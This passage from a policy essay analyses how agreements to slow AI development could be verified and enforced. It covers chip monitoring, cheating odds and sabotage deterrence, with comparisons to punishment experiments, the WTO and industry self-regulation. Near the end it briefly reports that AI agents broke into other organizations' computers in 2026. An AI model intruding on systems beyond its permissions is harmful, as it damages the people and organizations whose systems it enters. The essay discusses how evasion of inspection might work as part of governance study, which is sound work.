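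These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan had no evidence to guide the choice of how much countries value survival and control, and the other inputs are also assumptions about a scenario. The model also leaves out false alarms, as well as the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. If monitoring put secrets at risk as well as costing money, countries would accept less of it and the pause would fail sooner.

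Deterrence also gives weaker protection than it may seem to. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, the chance would still be 51 per cent at the start of the pause. This may be acceptable if governments calculate as they do in the model, but less so if one of them is reckless or misjudges the odds.

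Gan also replaces the assumed risks with the scenario's own, which are 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a completed pause. Racing is then so dangerous that a leader who discovers cheating would rather stay paused, and the follower knows this. Monitoring therefore cannot deter the follower from cheating until safety research has made a race less deadly, which takes 6.1 months. After that, cooperation can hold only until month 10.4.

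During Plan A's five-year pause, the growth of compute matters most. The plan is to get progress from more chips and suppress better algorithms, because chips are easier to monitor. But in Gan's model, the extra chips are why a late breach is so quick. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* preferred to restrict the supply of chips, not algorithms, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Gan's result gives some support to restricting chips, at least during the pause.

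### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that better algorithms could make the chips irrelevant. Another participant in that discussion expected researchers to find and publish a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to ban them from sharing advances. Plan A's side replied that the plan does slow algorithmic research, and that a ban on sharing would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Someone else noted that if American and Chinese officials both learned of such a method in secret, either government could use it without the other knowing.

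Baker and colleagues accept that limits on compute can't work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences, which is a more modest aim than MIRI's. An agreement with this aim also has to set out what governments will do with the extra time.

A dangerous project might hide its work by spreading it over many ordinary computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run of this kind reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialized chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could recruit secretly. A concealed hall of smuggled chips is a more realistic worry, and the argument against that worry depends on the estimate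 that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of chips.

The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of success below 10 per cent in its scenario and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. It would, but it would also slow China's open projects, and cheating would risk ending the agreement and its limits on the United States.

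Dasdan considers AI harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, newcomers face low barriers, and verification is impossible. The point about dual use is sound, and it is why limits would have to rely on inspecting what chips do rather than banning them. Calling verification impossible goes too far, since researchers have proposed methods that nobody has yet properly tried. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how fast countries at war adopt a useful weapon, but it is weaker evidence of what two powers at peace would do.

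Alexander calls Plan A's inspections "trustless", meaning they should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that governments would still have to trust the first declarations, the devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Better engineering can shorten that list, for instance by letting each side build its own checking equipment. But Friedman points out that monitoring can't give a country a reason to stay in an agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. In Gan's model, likewise, a country leaves once the pause is worth less to it than the cost of monitoring.

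### The US and China dialogue

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

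A dialogue and an incident channel don't limit training runs, so they give inspectors nothing to check. They could still be useful if the two governments used them to try out the simplest layers of verification. Lists of large data centres would be a natural place to start, because they reveal much less than training records and each side can already check many of the entries by satellite.

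## Enforcing an agreement without a higher authority

Inspectors can report that someone has broken an agreement, but somebody still has to respond. Inside a country, the police and courts do this at public expense. States have no police above them, so the parties to an agreement have to respond themselves, and they usually lose something by doing so.

### Who pays for punishment

Suppose any of the five firms can spend 1 to take 3 from a firm that races. A lone racer gains only 2.5, so one punisher is enough to deter it. But the other loyal firms benefit as much as the one that punishes, so each would rather leave the punishing to another. A firm that keeps the agreement but lets others do the punishing is a second-order free rider. As *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do, so punishment has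 the same free-rider problem it was meant to solve.

The loyal firms could all go back to racing, but each would lose the 1.5 a period that the agreement brings. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes this as a large loss to accept for stopping free riders. This is also why, according to *When Punishment Pays*, matching a partner's behaviour works well between two parties but breaks down in larger groups, where it hurts everyone.

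Second-order free riding, in which each firm leaves punishment to the others, can defeat enforcement even when punishing is worth the money. Suppose a racer will carry on for two more periods unless someone punishes it, and that its racing would cost each of the other four firms 2. Any of them would pay 1 to prevent that if nobody else would. If they can't agree on who acts, then in the equilibrium where all four behave alike, each punishes with a probability of about 21 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that nobody does. If the racer loses 3 however many firms punish it, it expects to lose about 1.8, which is less than the 2.5 it gains at once. The firms could deter it by naming a punisher in advance, because it would then expect to lose the full 3.

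*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) studied this situation in groups of four. One player could steal half of the others' money, and any one of the three victims could pay to restore everybody's. When paying cost each victim the same amount, and less than they had lost, at least one victim paid after 73 per cent of thefts. The rate rose to 81 per cent when one victim could act slightly more cheaply than the others, who mostly left it to that person. In the second half of the experiment, thieves also paid a penalty if a victim acted. Players then stole 39 per cent of the time in groups where the victims' costs were equal, and 21 per cent of the time in groups where one victim could act more cheaply.

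A dominant company or country may also enforce an agreement that equally powerful members would each leave the others to enforce, but the rest then depend on its goodwill.

The firms can also collect the money beforehand. If each of the five firms pays 0.2 into a fund, the fund can pay for one penalty, and the firms can treat a missed payment as a breach. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compared a fund of this kind with punishment by individuals, and some versions fined people who cooperated but didn't pay for punishment. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) gave a single leader the power to punish, and the leader spent what the followers chose to contribute.

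### What people do in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that agreements without a sword to back them are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this with groups of eight people drawing on a shared resource. Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other got about 21 per cent of the best possible return. Groups that could only fine each other used the resource more carefully, but the fines and the fees for imposing them reduced their net return to about 9 per cent. Groups that could talk repeatedly but not impose fines got 73 per cent. Groups that held one discussion and chose to adopt their own fines got about 90 per cent, although groups that choose this may be more cooperative to begin with.

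The players in that experiment stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, so punishing someone could pay off later. Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) removed most of that incentive in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. In each round, four students each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the giver lost 0.6 but the group gained overall. In some versions, students could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Everyone knew that each version lasted exactly ten rounds.

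| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

People punished readily, and more severely the further someone's contribution fell below the group's average. The last round matters most, because a purely selfish player would never pay to punish with no later rounds to influence. If everyone were selfish, the threat of punishment would be empty and nobody would contribute. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. People will even punish a partner they know they will never meet again, so second-order free riding (leaving others to do the punishing) is a smaller problem among angry people than among calculating ones.

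Anger can also lead people to punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished, the same ratio as in the five-firm example. In every city, some people punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, and in some cities they did so as harshly as they punished free riders.

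| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Letting students punish each other raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students contributed less in cities where they punished cooperators more. Revenge was probably one motive, since people were more likely to punish cooperators in the round after they had been punished themselves.

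Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police, which suggests it may be a poor substitute for them. However, a few dozen students can't represent a country, and the correlation doesn't show the direction of causation. In later work, Fehr found that the punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges made the decisions.

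People may at first avoid a group that can punish them, but choose to join it later. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes a 2006 experiment in which 84 people chose before each of 30 rounds whether to play with or without sanctions. Only 37 per cent chose sanctions in the first round, and they earned less at first because they spent so much on punishment. But contributions rose, punishment became rare, and by the last round 93 per cent had chosen sanctions.

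Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). Five cities met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants ended up choosing sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, those who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more in the last round than those who did not. Gürerk also found that people were less reluctant to join a group with sanctions when they had seen earlier results. A group that could reward its members but not punish them did badly, perhaps because cooperators mostly rewarded one another.

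This experiment is a poor guide to the five firms because the common project paid only the people who had joined that group, so anyone who left lost the benefit. But a firm that leaves a pact still benefits from the others' restraint.

The stakes were also small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 for two hours, including a fee for turning up, and punishment could only reduce those earnings. Nobody knew who had punished them. In a real dispute the offender usually knows and can retaliate, which may deter punishers or start a feud. Anonymity also removes friendships and reputations that would help people cooperate. Contributions appeared on a screen, so nobody had to argue about whether a violation had taken place. The experiments show that many people will pay to punish a free rider, but they don't show how much a government would risk to punish a violator.

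### Merchants and diamond dealers

Traders lose little when they punish a cheat by refusing to do business with him. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how this could have worked at the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant cities met partners they might never see again.

In the model, a trader pays a judge a small fee to find out whether a prospective partner owes damages from an earlier dispute. If the partner then cheats, the trader can complain, and the judge orders compensation. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but he keeps a record of those who don't, and nobody will deal honestly with them until they have paid.

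Only traders who checked their partner's record beforehand may complain afterwards. This rule deals with second-order free riding because each trader pays for the information to protect himself. Boycotts also do not depend on public spirit, since dealing with a known cheat is a bad risk.

The model shows that such a system could work without police, but the real fairs may not have been an example. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) argues that the counts of Champagne and other public authorities enforced contracts there.

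Diamond dealers are a better-documented case. A dealer can carry a fortune in his pocket and be abroad before a court hears a dispute. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club took their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead. The arbitrators could fine, suspend or expel a member. If he refused to pay an award, the club publicized his refusal, and diamond exchanges in other countries shut him out too. Many dealers also belonged to the same close religious communities, so a cheat could lose his standing among neighbours and relatives as well as his living.

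Exclusion is a weaker penalty when a group is large or its members keep changing. Suppose a dealer earns 1 a period by trading honestly and has a discount factor of 0.9, so his future business is worth 9 today. If everyone shuns him after he cheats, he won't cheat for less than 9. If only 60 per cent of his possible partners hear about it, he loses 5.4, so he gains by cheating someone out of 6. Newcomers may not know whom to ask about a dealer's record, and a member about to retire has little future business to lose.

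Exclusion also works less well against a big offender. A club loses little by expelling one dealer among hundreds, but if there are only five large firms, the other four may need the fifth as a supplier or customer.

### Retaliation between states

States usually respond to a broken agreement by withdrawing some of their own cooperation, which works best when they can target the offender. A country can raise tariffs on one offender's goods alone, but if it retaliates against a polluter by polluting more, it harms everyone. The ability to target retaliation may be one reason trade agreements have achieved their aims more reliably than most treaties.

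At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a complaint before a panel. If the panel agrees and the offender doesn't change its policy, the WTO can authorize the complainant to raise tariffs enough to match the harm it suffered. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. After the WTO ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion worth of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003.

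A threat of retaliation is weaker when a small country makes it against a large one. In a dispute over online gambling, WTO arbitrators decided in 2007 that Antigua and Barbuda could ask to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year, and the WTO authorized this in 2013. The sum was far too small to make the United States change its law. Small countries may also hurt themselves more than the offender by taxing imports they need.

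Limiting retaliation prevents feuds, but it also makes deterrence depend on enough victims retaliating. A firm that races gains 2.5 and takes 1 from each of its four rivals. If each rival may take back only what it lost, the racer loses 4 when all four retaliate, which is enough to deter it. When only two retaliate, it loses 2 and still profits from racing.

The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from taking effect and prevents authorized retaliation. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute for disputes among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join.

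Governments still retaliate, but often without an independent ruling on who broke the agreement or how large a response is fair. This happened in April 2025, when the United States and China raised tariffs on each other several times within days, to 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American ones. They agreed to cut them in May.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Sabotage is a more dangerous form of self-help. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking world dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could begin with spying and secret tampering, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their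 power supply, and bomb them as a last resort.

The proposal needs no treaty or court. It also largely avoids second-order free riding, at least between two great powers, because a state that stops a rival's breakout protects itself.

Sabotage would have to be quite reliable to deter racing, though. Suppose the five parties are states in the race with a prize of 10, where a lone racer gets 14 and joint restraint is worth 3.5 to each. If successful sabotage leaves the racer with nothing, racing alone is no better than restraint only when sabotage succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. Sabotage might succeed less often than that against a project that is well hidden or spread over many sites.

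Mistakes are also likely. Suppose one in 20 of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. A state that attacked every flagged project would mostly be attacking ordinary research, and its rival would have good reason to strike back.

The main difference from nuclear deterrence is that sabotage would come before any attack, based on a guess about what a project might become, whereas a nuclear state threatens to respond to an attack that nobody could miss. The saboteur would also be tempted to act early, before its rival could bury or move its computers. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among those who doubted that the scheme would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025)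 replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, and that states can reduce misunderstandings by talking to one another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities. Those steps would make a crisis less deadly. But the threat of sabotage makes verification harder, because a list of data centres that reassures a treaty partner would also show a saboteur where to strike. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms control.

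### A central enforcer

The strongest remedy is to create a higher authority. It could pay for enforcement out of taxes and punish any party that broke the rules, so nobody would have to volunteer to do it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for considering this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to require materials that are very hard to make. If anyone could have built an atomic bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities might not have survived its discovery.

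Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity. In the default condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few people willing to destroy the world if they could.

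The first two features call for different remedies. If one person in 100 million would use a home-made bomb, a world of eight billion would have about 80 such people. Threats of punishment won't stop somebody who is willing to die, so the police would have to prevent the attack. Bostrom calls this preventive policing. In an extreme version, everybody wears a device that continuously records sound and video for computers to check.

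In other cases, two governments might each see an advantage in striking first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe. These are multipolar traps, and Bostrom proposes solving them with global governance strong enough to overrule any state that refuses to cooperate.

Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and acknowledged that these powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. A government that can watch everyone could use the same equipment to crush its opponents. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that a world government would make totalitarian rule more likely to last, because people would have no freer or richer countries to compare it with. Even a small annual risk adds up, so an enforcer with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny has a 39 per cent chance of becoming one within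 a century.

An honest enforcer could also be wrong. It might ban a useful technology everywhere, or allow a dangerous one everywhere, and no country would be free to try something else and reveal the mistake.

A common proposal is to divide enforcement among several bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites but leaves sanctions to the United Nations Security Council. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve an action, and each approves 90 per cent of justified actions and 10 per cent of unjustified ones. They would approve only one unjustified action in a thousand, but they would also block about 27 per cent of justified ones. A veto lets a single member do more damage, as when Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the experts who monitored United Nations sanctions on North Korea.

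Governments can also limit what an enforcer controls. An agency that licenses uranium enrichment needs access to a few kinds of facility, but no authority over speech, taxes or anyone's home. This works when the danger depends on something scarce, as it does with nuclear weapons and, for now, with the most advanced AI, which is trained on scarce chips. It would be little help against Bostrom's home-made bomb, because an agency would have to watch everybody to control glass, metal and batteries.

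## When an industry polices itself

Firms that would resist a powerful outside enforcer sometimes set up their own. They know their business better than officials do, and they can act before a law passes. But they also have a reason to go easy on one another. The chemical, nuclear and clothing industries each tried policing themselves after a disaster, with very different rules about who checks the members and what happens to those that fail.

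### A code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which all its members (about 180 by the late 1990s) had to adopt. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

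The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but by no set amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the result to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but never did in the first decade. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far the association could go in penalizing members.

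Suppose the five firms form an association like this one, and membership is worth 0.8 to each in public goodwill. Outsiders can't see how any single member behaves, so a member that races enjoys the goodwill too. If the other four restrain themselves, a member gets 2.3 by doing the same and 4.8 by racing, so the gain from racing is still 2.5. Even certain expulsion would take away only 0.8, leaving a gain of 1.7.

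In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the code worked anyway, perhaps through embarrassment or shared know-how. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

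Members of the programme started out polluting more than similar firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members.

The difference between members and non-members is no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for fixed differences between firms. This is a weak test, because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early emissions more honestly than other firms. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the code did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped.

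An industry spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that a modern management system had replaced the programme's old codes, and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 every member also needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of that year, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies, who can spot a badly run control room more easily than a general auditor.

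INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all member companies. According to the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), executives must attend the meeting where the evaluations are discussed. The chairman of American Electric Power said that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired plants.

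Between visits, INPO tracks equipment, power output and mishaps. Companies can use this data to compare their plants with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a serious weakness through the data or a visit, it writes it up as an area for improvement, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes.

Insurance adds financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The blogger Jack Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He also traces INPO's origin to the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any one of their plants. The Act probably explains only a small part of INPO's origin, because in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor. A second accident could have cost owners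 far more by turning the public and the government against every plant in the country. The title of Rees's (1994) book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stands behind INPO and can close a plant. By 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The Claims Journal article plays down the NRC's importance and credits the chief executives' involvement and the tough private reviews. But executives may pay such close attention partly because they know the NRC could close their plants.

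The NRC may now be less of a threat. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a February 2026 discussion, warned that developments over the previous year had challenged the commission's independence. It suggested that INPO could speak up for a strong regulator, which is an unusual role for an industry body but a sensible one.

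Rees considered INPO a great success, and American reactors did become much more reliable, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans after the accident, and operators gained experience over the years. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO has also had failures. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid to a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage.

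### Clothing brands and a contract they couldn't ignore

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a campaign group that witnessed the agreement that followed, noted that almost every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry, including this one, happened in factories that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected.

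A brand that insisted on safer buildings would have paid more for its clothes than its rivals did. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which brands and two global unions signed in May 2013, addressed this by binding many brands at once. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs. They also had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them, so a factory that refused could lose every member brand as a customer. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award.

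The unions used this power against two brands, arguing among other things that the brands had not ensured that their suppliers could pay for repairs. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018 (IndustriALL, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*). The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement*, 2018). That is only about $13,000 per factory, but the brand would otherwise have had no legal duty to pay for buildings it didn't own. Both cases closed in July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). Because the brands settled, the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, and the settlement terms kept the second brand's name secret.

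By March 2022, the programme had barred 204 factories from supplying its members, about one in twelve of those it had ever covered, according to the International Accord (2023), which succeeded the original agreement. The remaining factories had completed 92 per cent of the repairs identified in their first inspections, but a high average can hide unfinished work that is among the most expensive and important. Of the 1,392 factories still covered, 832 had no fully verified system for putting out fires and 511 had not finished structural repairs.

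The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, has run the inspections since 2020. Factory owners sit on its board alongside the brands and unions, which makes it less independent of the factories it inspects. The council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories. Inspectors had confirmed that 81 per cent were fixed by June 2026, which left about 30,000 without confirmed fixes. The later figure includes hazards found on follow-up visits and uses a revised method, so the drop from 92 per cent doesn't mean that factories got worse.

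The repairs were meant to make work safer. The economists Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared Bangladeshi garment workers with workers in other industries and found that the garment workers' conditions improved after the disaster. But other things changed at the time, including a rise in the minimum wage, so the comparison can't isolate the Accord's effect.

The best experiment on safety took place under the Accord's weaker rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up after declining to join the Accord. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and cut off those that refused repairs, but unions were not parties to it and couldn't take its members to arbitration. Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance on a trial in 84 factories. The Alliance randomly chose some of them for stricter enforcement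 of a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Those factories complied better and became slightly safer, and she found no sign that wages or jobs suffered.

When the Alliance closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs, much the same as the Accord's figure. This counts against the view that the Accord's legal force made the difference, but many factories supplied members of both schemes, so the Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's pressure. Both figures also came from the organizations themselves.

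The Accord's membership has kept growing. By September 2026 it had 300 signatories, according to the International Accord, and it had extended its work to Pakistan. The Bangladesh programme includes 248 brands and covers 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. That agreement runs until 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. In updates collected with its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), the International Accord acknowledges that hundreds of factories still have hazards to fix. It also reports that a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka killed at least 16 people, on premises that no member had listed as a supplier.

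Renewal is a weak point because a brand can leave at that stage without breaching its agreement. Hugo Boss declined to renew its membership of the Pakistan programme in January 2026, although inspectors had found blocked exits and poor fire protection at factories linked to the company. After months of criticism, it agreed to rejoin from January 2027 (TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026).

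### What the stronger schemes have in common

| Scheme | Who checks | What a breach can lead to | Outside power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Each company checks itself | Offers of help, or expulsion in theory | None tied to the code |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate and membership | None tied to the code |
| INPO | INPO staff and other operators | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | The NRC |
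| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Lost customers for a factory, arbitration for a brand | Arbitrators and courts |
| Alliance | Outside engineers working for the brands' programme | Lost customers for a factory | None that unions could use |

Lenox (2004) noted in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This shared risk gives members a reason to police one another, but it may not restrain the firm causing the harm. Suppose a racing firm among the five creates a 25 per cent chance of an accident that would reduce every firm's payoff by 8. The racer expects to lose 2 from the accident risk but still gains 0.5 by racing. Each of the other four also expects to lose 2, on top of what it already loses from the racing, so they have a good reason to pay for inspectors.

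Inspections make little difference if the reports have no consequences. Higher insurance premiums and a visit from the regulator are serious penalties for a power company, as is the loss of most Western customers for a garment factory. Expulsion from a chemical trade association is not a serious penalty because the company can go on selling chemicals. The NRC and the courts also make the threats credible when other members would rather ignore violations. King and Lenox similarly concluded that an industry scheme may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each firm.

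King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, as well as impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules. According to a federal report he cited, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

### When outside checks disappointed

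Emissions data since then don't support that praise. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, covering the nine years before certification became compulsory and the six years after. They compared members' plants with others and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

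*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

By then Responsible Care had outside auditors, and its members still shared a reputation. The government also collected emissions data and enforced pollution laws, though a failed audit did not automatically trigger a government inspection. Outside checks and a shared reputation are evidently not enough. The lack of a penalty may explain why, but a simpler possibility is that auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, which it could have without emitting any less. The certificate was therefore a worse proxy for low pollution than an oil tanker's separate ballast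 tanks.

Anyone who blames a weak penalty for the failure of self-regulation also has to say beforehand how strong a penalty would be enough. Otherwise every failure will seem to confirm the explanation. A fair test would estimate, before looking at the results, what a member gains by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

Three well-known cases don't show which features matter. INPO and the Accord each combined several, so nobody can tell what either would have achieved with one fewer. The industries also differ, since INPO had a few dozen member companies, many of them local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, while the chemical industry had well over a thousand firms. The measures of success differ too. Researchers judged Responsible Care by pollution, whereas the Accord's main figures count repairs that the Accord required. Responsible Care might have looked like a success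 if researchers had judged it by how many of its practices members had adopted.

All three industries acted only after a notorious accident frightened them. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether companies would accept independent inspectors and heavy penalties before anything has gone badly wrong.

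## What AI developers have promised and done

AI developers began making safety promises in 2023, before any disaster like the ones that frightened the chemical, nuclear and clothing industries. They made more promises in 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. You can judge each promise by asking whom it binds, what it measures, who checks and what happens to a developer that breaks it.

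| Promise | Whom it binds | What it measures | Who checks | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies by September 2023 | Steps such as testing before release | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Whether a company has a safety policy and follows it | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
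| A company's own safety policy | The company that wrote it | What its models can do, and its safeguards | Mainly the company | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law backs the policy |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Whether internal controls exist and work | An auditor the company hires | No penalty in the accord |
| California's law, 2025 | Large developers | Whether a company follows its published policy and reports serious incidents | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |

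### Promises that nobody had to check

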